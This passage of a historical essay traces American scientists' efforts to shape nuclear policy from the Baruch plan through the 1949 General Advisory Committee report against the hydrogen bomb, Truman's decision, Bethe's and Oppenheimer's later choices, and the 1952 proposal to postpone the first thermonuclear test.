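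One explanation puts much of the blame on Baruch. The Nuclear Museum's introduction to the committee's letter of transmittal calls the original report an opportunity to avoid a nuclear arms race and stresses that Baruch altered its terms before the Soviets rejected them. The veto clause did give the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. It also did not help that on 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb against a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll, with foreign observers watching, and another later that month.

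But the order of steps was a problem in the original plan too. In the letter of transmittal, Acheson (1946) pointed out that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority began work. Production would stop at some later stage, which the letter did not specify. Even without Baruch's penalties, the Soviet Union would have faced foreign control of its uranium while the Americans kept their bombs for an unknown number of years.

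Stalin had also decided to build a bomb before the consultants met. In the Nuclear Museum's *James Hershberg's Interview* (2017), the historian James Hershberg says that within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin told his advisers "the equilibrium has been destroyed" and demanded a bomb as soon as possible. Charles Ferguson, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, thinks the Soviet Union wanted its own weapons before it would accept a plan that might leave the United States with a monopoly.

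Washington had little room to offer more. Byrnes distrusted the Soviets and saw no sense in surrendering the American lead, according to Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. American officials feared Soviet troops in eastern Europe while their own army was rapidly going home. The McMahon Act allowed a later treaty to override it, but the Senate would have had to approve that treaty in the same year that Congress voted for the death penalty to protect atomic secrets.

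The evidence therefore suggests that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had already ruled out an agreement. Better handling could have made the American offer look more sincere and perhaps kept the talks going longer, but it is hard to find a version that both Stalin and the Senate would have accepted. Oppenheimer moved toward this view. In a speech at the National War College in September 1947, he still defended the proposals as sound, but he said that the two countries' "deep conflicts of interest" were destroying the basis for them.

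Bohr had wanted a private approach to Stalin during the war. By 1946 it was too late for that, and these events do not settle whether it would have gone better.

### Why the open campaign did better than the petitions

Szilard helped to lead both the petition of July 1945 and the campaign against the May-Johnson bill that October. He was no more tactful in the second effort, but he had more ways to apply pressure. In July he had to reach President Truman through a chain of officials, any of whom could stop him. In October he could approach hundreds of members of Congress, and when May closed the hearings after a day, he could complain to the newspapers. Secrecy had also kept the Chicago and Oak Ridge signers apart in July, but by October they could testify together and recruit allies who were not scientists.

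The scientists' timing was also better, because they attacked the May-Johnson bill within days of its introduction, while the petition had reached Stimson's office after the order to bomb had gone out. Delaying the bill helped them, since Congress could not create a new agency without passing a law. In July 1945 a delay would have required someone to halt a military operation already under way.

Powerful people could also accept civilian control, because Truman and McMahon wanted a strong atomic program and could have one under civilians. Asking leaders to give up an attack they expected to shorten the war, or a monopoly they expected to last for years, was a much larger request. Congress gave the scientists civilian control but refused them openness once openness seemed to threaten the monopoly.

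Oppenheimer's plan for international control reached the President, became the basis of American policy and was published before the negotiations began. Good access and timing were not enough, because the plan also needed the consent of Stalin, whom no American scientist could lobby and whose own physicists were building a bomb.

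## The General Advisory Committee against the hydrogen bomb, 1949

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American scientists had been working slowly on a hydrogen bomb for years. Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee (GAC) had supported that work since early 1947. Two months after the Soviet test, while other scientists and officials were demanding an all-out effort, the committee came out against the weapon.

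### How the advisers changed their minds

Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller discussed a hydrogen bomb over lunch in early 1942, before Los Alamos existed. The physicist Hans Bethe later recalled that they expected the fission bomb to be simple enough to leave most of their time for the larger weapon. By February 1944, theorists at Los Alamos feared that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to ignite. Adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, would lower the temperature needed, but tritium was extremely hard to make. Oppenheimer gave the hydrogen bomb a low priority for the rest of the war, though Galison and Bernstein found that he and Fermi both urged Washington to pursue it once peace came. On 16 June 1945, the day it rejected a demonstration of the atomic bomb, the Scientific Panel put thermonuclear weapons first in its proposals for future research.

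In late September 1945 the Panel advised against building the Super, though in June its four members had seen no acceptable alternative to using the atomic bomb on Japan. Arthur Compton explained to Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, that they "should prefer defeat in war to a victory" won through the human disaster the weapon would cause. Compton thought the government might reconsider in ten years, when an international authority could perhaps make the work safe. Teller disagreed with the Panel. He wrote to Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years, and that international control would be more stable if everyone knew the full danger.

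All four members of the Panel later changed their minds, two of them twice. By February 1947, soon after the Baruch plan failed, Fermi was urging the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to take the next steps toward the Super. Oppenheimer objected that it might be wiser not to push weapons work because so many scientists disliked it, but the rest of the GAC overruled him. By 1948 Compton believed the United States had to have the weapon first. Ernest Lawrence campaigned for it in 1949.

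The GAC supported modest work in these years. In June 1948 it recommended a "booster," a fission bomb with a little deuterium and tritium at its core. When these gases fuse, they release neutrons that split more of the surrounding nuclei. James Conant was uneasy about any step toward the Super, but Fermi answered that it was unwise "to remain in ignorance of the possibilities." Teller later counted only three senior physicists, himself included, who had worked on the Super from 1947 to 1949, for a total of about eleven months.

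Most of these changes in position followed relations with the Soviet Union. The scientists opposed the Super while they hoped for an international agreement and supported it again once that hope faded. The GAC's turn against the Super in October 1949 does not fit the pattern, because the Soviet test had made an agreement look less likely. Galison and Bernstein fault the committee for never explaining how it could support slow work for almost three years and then oppose the weapon when others wanted to speed up.

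A letter Oppenheimer sent Conant on 21 October gives part of an explanation. He wrote that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon," but he saw dangers in the country becoming "committed to it as the way to save the country and the peace." Having a few theorists calculate whether the Super could work did not commit the government to having one, but a crash program would. Yet nine days later Oppenheimer signed a statement that nobody should ever build it. He later attributed this to Conant, who had said that the Super would be built over his dead body. Oppenheimer suggested to an interviewer that going along with Conant had been a mistake.

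### The demand for a crash program

On 5 October, Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, called for a "quantum jump" past the Soviet Union, with an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that produced the first atomic bomb. The same day he described the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, to Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. According to the official history of the AEC, the Department of Energy's *Research*, Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super but wanted Strauss to bring the question to the White House quickly.

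Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez flew to Los Alamos and then to Washington, where they had lunch with Senator Brien McMahon. McMahon had written the law on civilian control and chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The two physicists argued that the Soviets could hardly match American output of ordinary atomic bombs and so had a strong reason to try for the Super first. They cited Pyotr Kapitsa's expertise in light elements as a reason for alarm, but almost four years earlier he had withdrawn from the committee that ran the Soviet project.

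Lawrence and Alvarez also offered to build a reactor that could make tritium. Alvarez recalled that David Lilienthal, the chairman, was the only commissioner who resisted, and that he turned his chair around and looked out of the window.

Meanwhile, Teller tried to bring Bethe back to Los Alamos. Bethe was leaning toward accepting until he talked with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if the United States won, the world that remained would not be the one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe turned Teller down.

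### The weekend of 28 to 30 October

Lilienthal had called a special meeting of the GAC, and eight of its nine members came to Washington. They heard George Kennan of the State Department speak on Soviet policy and Bethe on the technical problems. On Saturday the military leaders came. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that the Super's main value would be psychological.

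Lilienthal's diary shows the committee still divided that afternoon. Conant opposed the Super outright on moral grounds. Hartley Rowe, an engineer, agreed and said, "We built one Frankenstein." Oliver Buckley, the head of Bell Laboratories, saw no moral difference between one bomb and another many times its size. Conant replied that there were grades of morality. Fermi thought the country had to explore the weapon and could decide later whether to use it. Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, expected the government to go ahead and thought the only question was who would be willing to join in.

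By Sunday all eight opposed a crash program. Lilienthal telephoned Conant the next day to congratulate him, believing that without him the committee might well have favored the Super. Rabi and Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, also remembered Conant as the leader.

In the first part of its report, the General Advisory Committee recommended expanding the nuclear arsenal. It was not satisfied with the production of fissionable material and wanted the AEC to study new plants and reactors without ruling any out as too expensive. It also recommended more effort on tactical weapons, for use on the battlefield, and a new reactor whose products would include tritium for boosters. York stresses this part because many people later believed that Oppenheimer and Conant had opposed nuclear weapons in general. The government followed this advice and substantially increased the production of fissionable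 material, but it rejected the committee's advice to limit the arsenal.

No member was willing to endorse developing the Super at high priority. Designers could not learn much from small experiments, because only exploding a complete device would show whether the deuterium would burn. They might need many tests to find a design that worked, or to establish that none would. Still, the committee gave a determined effort "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years." Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to support a moral objection. York answers that nobody could have given a more favorable forecast in 1949. Robert Serber, a physicist who spoke to the committee that weekend about Lawrence's reactor, already thought, correctly, that the design of the time would never work. American scientists found a different design in 1951 and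 tested it the next year.

All eight members agreed that a Super could not be limited to military targets and that its use would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. They hoped the world could avoid the weapon and thought it wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort "at the present moment." They disagreed about how firmly to renounce it, and explained their positions in two annexes.

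### Never, or not unless the Soviets do

Conant, Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Rowe, Buckley and the metallurgist Cyril Smith signed the majority annex, which York attributes to Conant. They wrote that a Super "should never be produced." In their view, the only reason to have one was to devastate a vast area with a single bomb, so it might become "a weapon of genocide." They feared the radioactivity from even a few of them, and expected world opinion to turn against a country that owned one. They argued that by declining to build it, the United States could set an example and put some limit on how total a war could become.

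The majority also had to show that the country would be safe if the Soviets went ahead. They argued that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet Super with comparable effect using its existing atomic bombs. The second argument was awkward because they also described the Super as "a totally different category" of weapon.

McMahon attacked the moral distinction between the Super and fission bombs in a long letter to Truman on 21 November. He asked what moral difference there could be between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 fission bombs that destroyed the same area. DuBridge answered a few weeks later without relying on a sharp line between the two weapons. He wrote that a great step toward weapons of terror could only worsen the country's moral position, whatever it was. He thought that if the position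 was already bad, the country should try to improve it.

Fermi and Rabi used even stronger language in their own annex. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to tell the world that starting to develop it would be wrong. Their practical proposal was more cautious. They suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop or build such weapons. They thought the pledge did not need inspectors, because no country could perfect a Super without testing it and other countries would very probably detect the test. An American aircraft had just detected the Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive debris over the North Pacific. Until the Soviets tested a Super, both they and the United States could continue with theory and calculation, but that alone would not give either country a usable bomb.

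Fermi and Rabi did not say what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused to sign or broke its word. The Department of Energy presumes that they would then have reluctantly favored building the Super. Galison and Bernstein read them the same way, and ask why a Soviet Super should require an American one if atomic bombs were adequate for retaliation, as Fermi and Rabi also wrote.

The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. He had served on the committee that wrote the Franck Report in 1945. On 14 October he wrote to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a tremendous effort on the Super but had been "unable to come to the conclusion that we should not" make it. He added that he would need good arguments before he had the courage to recommend against it. Seaborg later said he had written in a conciliatory way because he hoped to persuade Oppenheimer. It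 is unclear whether Oppenheimer showed the letter to the committee. Galison and Bernstein doubt that such weak support would have changed anyone's opinion.

### DuBridge's arithmetic

The GAC met again on 2 and 3 December, and Oppenheimer reported that no member wanted to change his view. DuBridge then wrote to Lilienthal to explain why he thought the Super's military advantage was small.

Blast spreads out in three dimensions, so the distance at which it does a given amount of damage grows only as the cube root of the energy. The area of damage grows as the square of that distance, or as the two-thirds power of the energy:

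area ∝ energy^(2/3), so 1,000^(2/3) = 100

A Super with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would reach ten times as far and destroy 100 times the area. Few targets were that large, so much of the destruction would be wasted. DuBridge estimated that thirty atomic bombs, each aimed separately, could probably destroy any realistic target just as well.

DuBridge then calculated that igniting a Super would take the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and that making its tritium would take reactor time that could have produced the material for four more. One Super would thus use the equivalent of eight atomic bombs to do the work of thirty, an advantage of nearly four to one. Allowing for the extra time and effort of developing it, he put the advantage at only two or three to one.

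A single bomb would be easier to deliver than thirty, but DuBridge thought the bombers would need an escort of about the same size in either case. Ships could carry a much larger Super than aircraft, but this would help the Soviet Union more, since it had fewer important port cities to lose. Paul Fine, a physicist on the AEC staff, similarly found that unless Supers were very large, they would damage hardly more area than the fission bombs that the same materials and plants could produce.

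McMahon, who supported the Super, made the good point that even if only a few targets justified one, using it there would free many atomic bombs for use elsewhere. DuBridge's calculation was reasonable for the 1949 design, which needed a lot of tritium, but it was a poor guide to the hydrogen bombs in the American arsenal by 1957. Those bombs burned lithium deuteride, a solid that produces tritium during the explosion, which eliminated most of the reactor time needed to make it beforehand.

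### From the committee to the President

On 9 November, Lilienthal sent Truman the commissioners' views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), with the GAC's report as an appendix. The scientists' full argument reached the White House ten days after they wrote it. Neither the Franck Report nor Szilard's petition had reached the White House so completely or so quickly.

The commissioners accepted several of the GAC's technical points, including that the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test, but they split over what to do. Lilienthal, the physicist Henry Smyth and Sumner Pike advised against developing the Super at that time. Smyth added that the government could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead, and he wanted an early review if new talks on international control failed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to raise international control with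 the Soviets through secret channels, and to build the weapon if that failed or seemed unlikely to produce results soon.

Truman appointed Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson as a committee to advise him. Johnson supported the Super from the start, so Acheson's view mattered most. Acheson knew Oppenheimer from their work on international control in 1946 and listened to his case in private. Acheson's aide Gordon Arneson, who had been secretary of the Interim Committee in 1945, recalled Acheson's reaction: "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" Oppenheimer had been planning to appeal directly to Truman, but he apparently gave up hope after this conversation.

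The argument became public by accident. Senator Edwin Johnson, the sponsor of the May-Johnson bill, mentioned the Super on television on 1 November while complaining that scientists leaked secrets. The *Washington Post* reported the remark on 18 November, and Truman ordered government employees and scientific advisers not to discuss the subject publicly.

The order did the most harm to the insiders who opposed the Super. Their report had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, and Conant believed that a decision to build the weapon would last only if the country accepted it morally. Scientists without government posts remained free to speak, and several of the best known, such as Arthur Compton and the chemist Harold Urey, spoke in favor of the weapon. Some opponents later blamed secrecy for their defeat, but they may have overestimated public support for their position.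 A poll taken around the time of Truman's decision found 73 percent for the Super and 18 percent against, although about half of those polled would have preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States to lack it. They thought the Super might deter a war, would add flexibility in fighting one, and promised to use ore more efficiently in very large explosions. They held that these advantages "decisively outweigh the possible social, psychological and moral objections," and that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing the weapon.

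In a paper on 13 January 1950, the Joint Chiefs answered the GAC in detail. They denied that they meant to destroy large cities for their own sake and called it folly to argue in wartime that one weapon was more immoral than another. They saw no need for a crash program and asked instead for a prompt effort to find out whether the Super could work. That request was much harder for the GAC to oppose than the plan it had met to consider in October. Buckley, who had signed the majority annex, had written in December that he favored a thorough study of the Super and did not want the country to publicly renounce research on it.

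Truman thought the paper "made a lot of sense." Lilienthal wanted to send it to the GAC for a reply, but Truman considered it confidential advice, so the scientists never had a chance to answer it.

On 27 January Smyth and Pike told the Joint Committee that they no longer had a settled view. Truman's three advisers, Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal, met on the morning of 31 January. Acheson proposed that the President approve work to find out whether a Super was possible and leave any decision on production for later. Johnson had the part on production removed, and Acheson did not resist. Lilienthal joined the recommendation but objected that the government had not examined its growing reliance on weapons of mass destruction. Acheson disagreed with little of this, but he thought the pressure from Congress was too great for more delay.

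They went straight to the White House and spent seven minutes with Truman. He told them that the United States should never use such weapons, but that Soviet behavior left no choice except to make them. When Lilienthal began to explain his objection, Truman interrupted to say that a quiet study would have been possible if Senator Johnson had not spoken on television. Later that day, in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that he had told the AEC to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons," including the hydrogen bomb.

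Lilienthal told the GAC the news that afternoon. He wrote in his diary that the meeting was like a funeral party, especially when he said they were all gagged. Some members spoke of resigning, but he urged them to stay.

The report had at least slowed the decision. Lilienthal reminded Acheson that if the AEC had supported the Super in November, nobody would have considered the larger questions. Truman also ordered a review of national strategy along with the new program. But the GAC suffered for taking a moral position. McMahon told his committee that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had gone far beyond their competence, and the Department of Energy judges that they had given up their protection as technical advisers and exposed themselves to political attack. The Scientific Panel had also given political advice in 1945, while claiming no special competence, but its advice matched what the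 government already planned to do.

### Would waiting have been safe?

In 1975 York, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the GAC's advice. He started from the record of tests. In November 1952 the United States tested Mike, the first superbomb, at 10 megatons, and King, a fission bomb, at half a megaton. The Soviet test of August 1953 used some thermonuclear fuel but was probably less powerful than King, and the Soviet Union did not test a true superbomb until November 1955.

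York then imagined two alternatives. In both, the United States improves its fission bombs but does not develop the Super, while the Soviets ignore this restraint and test their bomb in August 1953, as they actually did. The Americans detect the test and start a crash program. York thought this program would take no longer than the actual one did after January 1950, and perhaps less time, because the Americans would have better computers and the results of the booster tests.

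| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In York's more probable case, the Soviets would develop the bomb later because they would have no Mike explosion to show them that a better design existed and no fallout from it to analyze. Even in the worst case, they would gain a lead of a few months at most. Both countries would then need several years to turn a test device into a large stockpile, and the United States had more factories. In the meantime, it would have King and a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs. York concluded that waiting would almost surely not have led to disaster.

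*Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, supports York on the timing. It describes the device the Soviets tested in August 1953 as a large boosted fission bomb, which puts the real American lead at three years. Many people had treated that test as the equal of Mike, which made the lead look like barely ten months and Truman's decision look just in time.

York's more probable alternative is less certain because it assumes the Soviets needed a hint from Mike. Historians still argue about how they arrived at the design that worked, which they called the Third Idea. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* finds Andrei Sakharov's own account of its origin puzzlingly vague. It also points to Soviet documents showing how much Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist and Soviet spy, had to do with the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had attended a conference on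 the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946. If the Soviets could have reached the Third Idea without Mike, they might have tested a superbomb well before 1957. That would be closer to York's worst case, which he also considered safe.

York knew the dates of the Soviet tests, which the advisers did not know in 1949. Los Alamos had assumed in its planning that the Soviet Union would not have an atomic bomb before 1952. John Manley, an associate director there who later opposed the Super, warned his colleagues in October 1949 that they knew almost nothing about Soviet progress. York also measured safety by the size of the arsenals, but Dean had worried about the confidence of Western Europe. A single Soviet atomic bomb had just caused an uproar in Washington. A Soviet superbomb with no American equivalent would have caused a larger one, even if the military balance had hardly changed.

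Sakharov, who joined the Soviet thermonuclear work in 1948, dismissed in his memoirs the idea that the Soviet Union would have agreed with the United States not to develop the hydrogen bomb. He thought Stalin and the men around him would have seen any American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have tried to exploit it either way. The timing of the Soviet program supports him. According to AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the physicist Igor Tamm was ordered to help study a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year before the American debate. Oppenheimer had told Alvarez over lunch that October weekend that the Soviets would not build the Super if the Americans did not, which was almost certainly wrong while Stalin lived.

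But York's argument does not depend on Stalin's cooperation, since York assumed that the Soviets would continue regardless. Sakharov's judgment weakens the majority's hope of leading by example, and it suggests that a pledge of the kind Fermi and Rabi wanted was very unlikely before 1953. It does not show that waiting would have been dangerous, unless the Soviets could have moved faster than they did, even with less to learn from American tests.

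Waiting might also have made an agreement possible after Stalin died in March 1953. In York's alternative scenarios, neither country tests a superbomb until the autumn of 1955, so Eisenhower and the new Soviet leaders would have had about two and a half years to agree not to test one. York thought the chance of such an agreement was much less than even, and an American crash program would have been under way for most of that time. He still thought the possible gain was large enough to justify a small risk.

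Truman could also have made the offer without giving up the weapon. Dean and Strauss, who supported the Super, had suggested approaching Moscow secretly before building it, and Smyth, who opposed it, had suggested new negotiations. If Stalin had refused, as Sakharov's account suggests he would have, the United States would have lost a few months on a bomb it expected to take at least three years. The GAC's majority insisted on unconditional renunciation, which made it easier for Acheson to reject their advice without considering this smaller step.

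## Staying after defeat: Bethe, Oppenheimer and the security hearing, 1950 to 1954

When David Lilienthal told the General Advisory Committee (GAC) on the afternoon of 31 January 1950 that Truman had approved the hydrogen bomb, some members asked him whether they should resign. Lilienthal, who was about to retire from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), thought resigning "would be very bad." He wrote in his diary that several might leave soon anyway, because they felt their standing had suffered. According to Galison and Bernstein, Oppenheimer needed special encouragement to stay.

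The members had good reasons to leave. Truman had rejected their advice on the largest question they had been asked, and they had just learned that they could not discuss it in public. Six of them had signed a statement that nobody should ever produce the weapon. If they stayed, they would have to advise the AEC on how to build it. A joint resignation would also have shown the public that something was wrong, even if secrecy kept the scientists from explaining it.

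Oppenheimer later testified that Secretary of State Acheson had sent word through James Conant that if Conant or Oppenheimer resigned, it would harm the national interest by stirring up debate on a settled matter. An opponent of the bomb might have wanted that debate, but resigning would also have meant giving up influence over reactors and fission weapons, on which the government usually listened to the GAC. Supporters of the Super would probably have filled the empty seats.

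No one on the committee resigned, and it accepted the decision but did little to help carry it out. Los Alamos badly needed theorists, and its director, Norris Bradbury, complained in March that GAC members had a duty "not to be neutral or apathetic," whatever their personal feelings. He said Oppenheimer had been neutral so far and hoped someone could persuade him to do more. The Harvard physicist Julian Schwinger would not come to Los Alamos as things stood, but Bradbury thought he might if Conant, Harvard's president, told him it was appropriate.

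Teller made a similar complaint to William Borden, Senator McMahon's chief aide. Borden concluded in May that the opponents were loyally trying to carry out Truman's decision, but he doubted that people who felt so strongly could give their best effort. Because the scientists had stayed, critics could treat even their silence as obstruction.

### Bethe's public campaign

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, was a consultant there but not a member of the GAC. In the autumn of 1949 he had turned down Teller's invitation to work on the Super, although he had taken out a patent on such a device earlier that year. In February 1950 he told Bradbury that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security." He said he would stay out of all discussions of it but might reconsider if war broke out.

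On 3 February, Bethe and eleven other physicists called on the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. Nine days later he appeared on Eleanor Roosevelt's television program with Einstein, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer. Bethe asked whether Americans should defend their values by obliterating Russian cities and the people in them. The only reason he saw to develop the bomb was that the Soviet Union might get it first and force the United States to surrender.

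Oppenheimer could not discuss the weapon itself, so he talked about secrecy. In *Fateful Decision*, his remarks printed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Oppenheimer (1950) argued that the relevant facts would help an enemy little but were indispensable for understanding policy. He went further in private. Bethe wrote to Victor Weisskopf on 14 February that he had talked at length with Oppenheimer, who very much agreed with what they were doing and stressed "the necessity of keeping the issue alive." Oppenheimer broke no rule by encouraging them, but he was less neutral than Bradbury supposed.

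Bethe also wrote a long article for the April issue of *Scientific American*. He argued that a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy the liberties and values it was meant to protect, and that they would not return for a very long time. In March the AEC forbade its employees and consultants to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of thermonuclear weapons. It then demanded cuts to Bethe's article after printing had begun. The publisher stopped the presses, and an AEC officer watched as workers burned about 3,000 copies. The AEC objected to a few technical passages, not to the moral argument, although much of the technical information was already in print.

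Around the time of Truman's announcement, Americans were almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement before going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. In March, 68 percent wanted to seek international control first and 23 percent did not. The physicists may have contributed to this change. More than three-fifths of those polled still expected the attempt to fail.

Truman was unmoved. After watching Eleanor Roosevelt's program, he remarked that the country needed great intellects like Einstein but had to balance them with other kinds of people. On 10 March he secretly approved preparations for producing hydrogen bombs, before anyone knew how to make one. The news that Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos had helped persuade him. The government gave up the idea of a pause just as the public had begun to favor one, and few people outside the government knew.

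### Korea and a new design

The Korean War began in June 1950, and Chinese troops entered it in the autumn. Bethe and several others who had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb now reluctantly agreed to consult on it, though Bethe still hoped it would prove impossible. Enrico Fermi, who had called the weapon evil in any light, went to Los Alamos to work on the calculations with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam.

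Others had joined before the Korean War. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist, was on sabbatical in Europe when the AEC asked for his help, and he did not want to go. At breakfast in Copenhagen, he mentioned his doubts to Niels Bohr, who in 1944 had tried to prevent an arms race. Bohr replied that only the bomb had kept the Soviet Union from dominating all of Europe. Wheeler left for Los Alamos. He later tried to recruit his former student Richard Feynman. He told Feynman that the chance of war by September 1951 was at least 40 percent and that the shortage of theorists was terrifying, but Feynman declined.

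For a time Bethe's hope looked reasonable. Fermi and Ulam found that burning deuterium would probably not sustain itself. The estimated need for tritium kept rising, and Gordon Dean, now chairman of the AEC, told Congress in November that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 fission bombs. Teller went before the GAC that autumn determined but without new ideas. An official panel led by Oppenheimer then advised that the hydrogen bomb was a long-range project, unlikely to succeed within five years, and that Los Alamos should concentrate on fission weapons. Lewis Strauss, who had left the AEC, compared relying on such advisers to giving a campaign to "a commander who did not want to fight."

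The forecast soon proved wrong. On 9 March 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed a different way to use the fission bomb that sets off the larger weapon. Earlier designs had used it mainly to heat the fuel, which lost its heat too quickly. The new design used x-rays from the fission bomb to compress the fuel first. Nuclei collide more often in denser fuel, so fusion can release energy faster than the heat escapes. The weapon now looked practical and comparatively cheap.

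In June Oppenheimer hosted a meeting of the GAC, the AEC and the leading weapons physicists at Princeton. Teller recalled that Oppenheimer warmly supported the new approach. In 1954 Oppenheimer explained that when scientists see something "technically sweet," they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He thought one could reasonably have argued that the 1949 program made little technical sense, but that nobody could say this of the new design.

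This explains only part of Oppenheimer's change of mind. The new design undermined the argument about cost that Lee DuBridge had worked out in December 1949, but it did not answer the GAC majority's moral objection, and a cheaper bomb that worked would increase the danger to civilians. Oppenheimer could argue that the Soviets might now find the same design, but in 1949 he had believed that atomic bombs were enough to deter them. By 1951 he seems to have accepted that he had lost the moral argument, and he did not raise it again over the new design.

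### Bethe's reasons

Bethe joined the work in earnest once the new design appeared. He had always left open the possibility of helping if the Soviets seemed likely to get the weapon first, and he now believed that a race was on. In a 1968 interview he said he had also returned because somebody else would do the work if he did not, and because he might still be a force for disarmament at Los Alamos.

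Bethe had originally hoped to help prove the hydrogen bomb impossible, and the calculations of 1950 gave that hope some support. But Fermi and Ulam had ruled out only one design, the old Super, and no calculation could rule out every design. The old Super's failure pushed Ulam and Teller to look for something else, so an opponent who searched honestly and well for obstacles could end up helping to develop the weapon.

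The second reason is more convincing for the program as a whole than for each physicist. Teller and Ulam made the decisive advance without Bethe, and the project succeeded without Feynman. But the men running it did not think theorists were interchangeable. Wheeler told Feynman that he would make more difference at Princeton than anywhere else in the country. Bethe was at least as valuable, and Teller later praised his contribution. Bethe's refusal might have delayed the bomb by some months, but it could not have stopped it.

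In a history of the project written for the AEC in May 1952, Bethe argued that the new design had come about through "a series of accidents" and that the calculations of 1950 would have led almost any other scientist to give up. If so, the Soviet Union might have taken years to find it, and the race that brought Bethe back was less urgent than he had thought. He was also defending Los Alamos against the charge of delay, which gave him a reason to stress how unpredictable the discovery had been.

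After Bethe returned to Los Alamos, he stopped campaigning publicly against the hydrogen bomb, but he could speak privately to officials with current knowledge of the program. This access brought little restraint before 1954, though it later helped him work for a test ban.

Bethe never seems to have been fully satisfied with his decision. He told Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954 that his inner troubles had stayed with him and that he still felt he might have done the wrong thing. In the 1968 interview he said he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist. In 1995 he called on scientists in every country to stop developing nuclear weapons.

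### The attempt to postpone the first test

By early 1952, Oppenheimer was losing his position as an adviser. He had helped write a secret study, Project Vista, which urged the armed forces to prepare for nuclear war on the battlefield and rely less on bombing cities. This angered the Air Force, and its secretary, Thomas Finletter, tried to deny him access to top-secret papers. Four chemists wrote to Truman asking him not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the GAC. They included Harold Urey, who had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes in 1945, and Farrington Daniels, who had run the Chicago poll. Wendell Latimer of Berkeley accused Oppenheimer of "constant opposition" to new weapons, though the GAC had pressed for more fission bombs and a wider range of them.

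Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge attended their last GAC meeting on 14 June 1952. Conant wrote in his diary that he was through with "a bad business now threatening to become really bad!!"

But Oppenheimer still had one official route, the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, which Acheson had appointed that spring and Oppenheimer chaired. The other members were Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency, John Dickey, the head of Dartmouth College, and Joseph Johnson, the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record a long discussion on 6 May about why the existing proposals were making no progress. Paul Nitze, the department's policy planner, saw no chance of inspecting or limiting arms without an armistice in Korea. Oppenheimer warned that time was not necessarily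 on America's side.

Near the end of the meeting, Bush suggested that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. This would show whether the Soviet Union was sincere without requiring inspectors on its territory. Fermi and Isidor Rabi had made a similar proposal in 1949. By 1952 there was a deadline, because the AEC had scheduled a full-scale test of the new design for 1 November.

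The panel developed Bush's idea into a memorandum on the timing of the test, arguing that neither country could develop the weapon without testing and that the United States would be safer if neither did. An agreement not to begin testing would no longer be possible once the Americans had tested. The panel also disliked holding the test three days before a presidential election, since the next president would have to live with the consequences and postponing it would leave the choice to him.

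A delay would have put the United States at little disadvantage. The device weighed about 80 tons, and no aircraft could carry it. Officials expected that hydrogen bombs could not enter the stockpile until about 18 months after a successful test. Preparations could have continued during the talks.

The proposal had two weaknesses. Stalin was still alive, and there is no evidence that he would have accepted. The promise also needed a clear definition of a hydrogen bomb. In May 1951 the United States had exploded a device that burned some thermonuclear fuel, and the Soviet device of August 1953 would be equally hard to classify. But a Soviet refusal would have delayed the United States by only a few months, and it would have shown the allies that Washington had tried.

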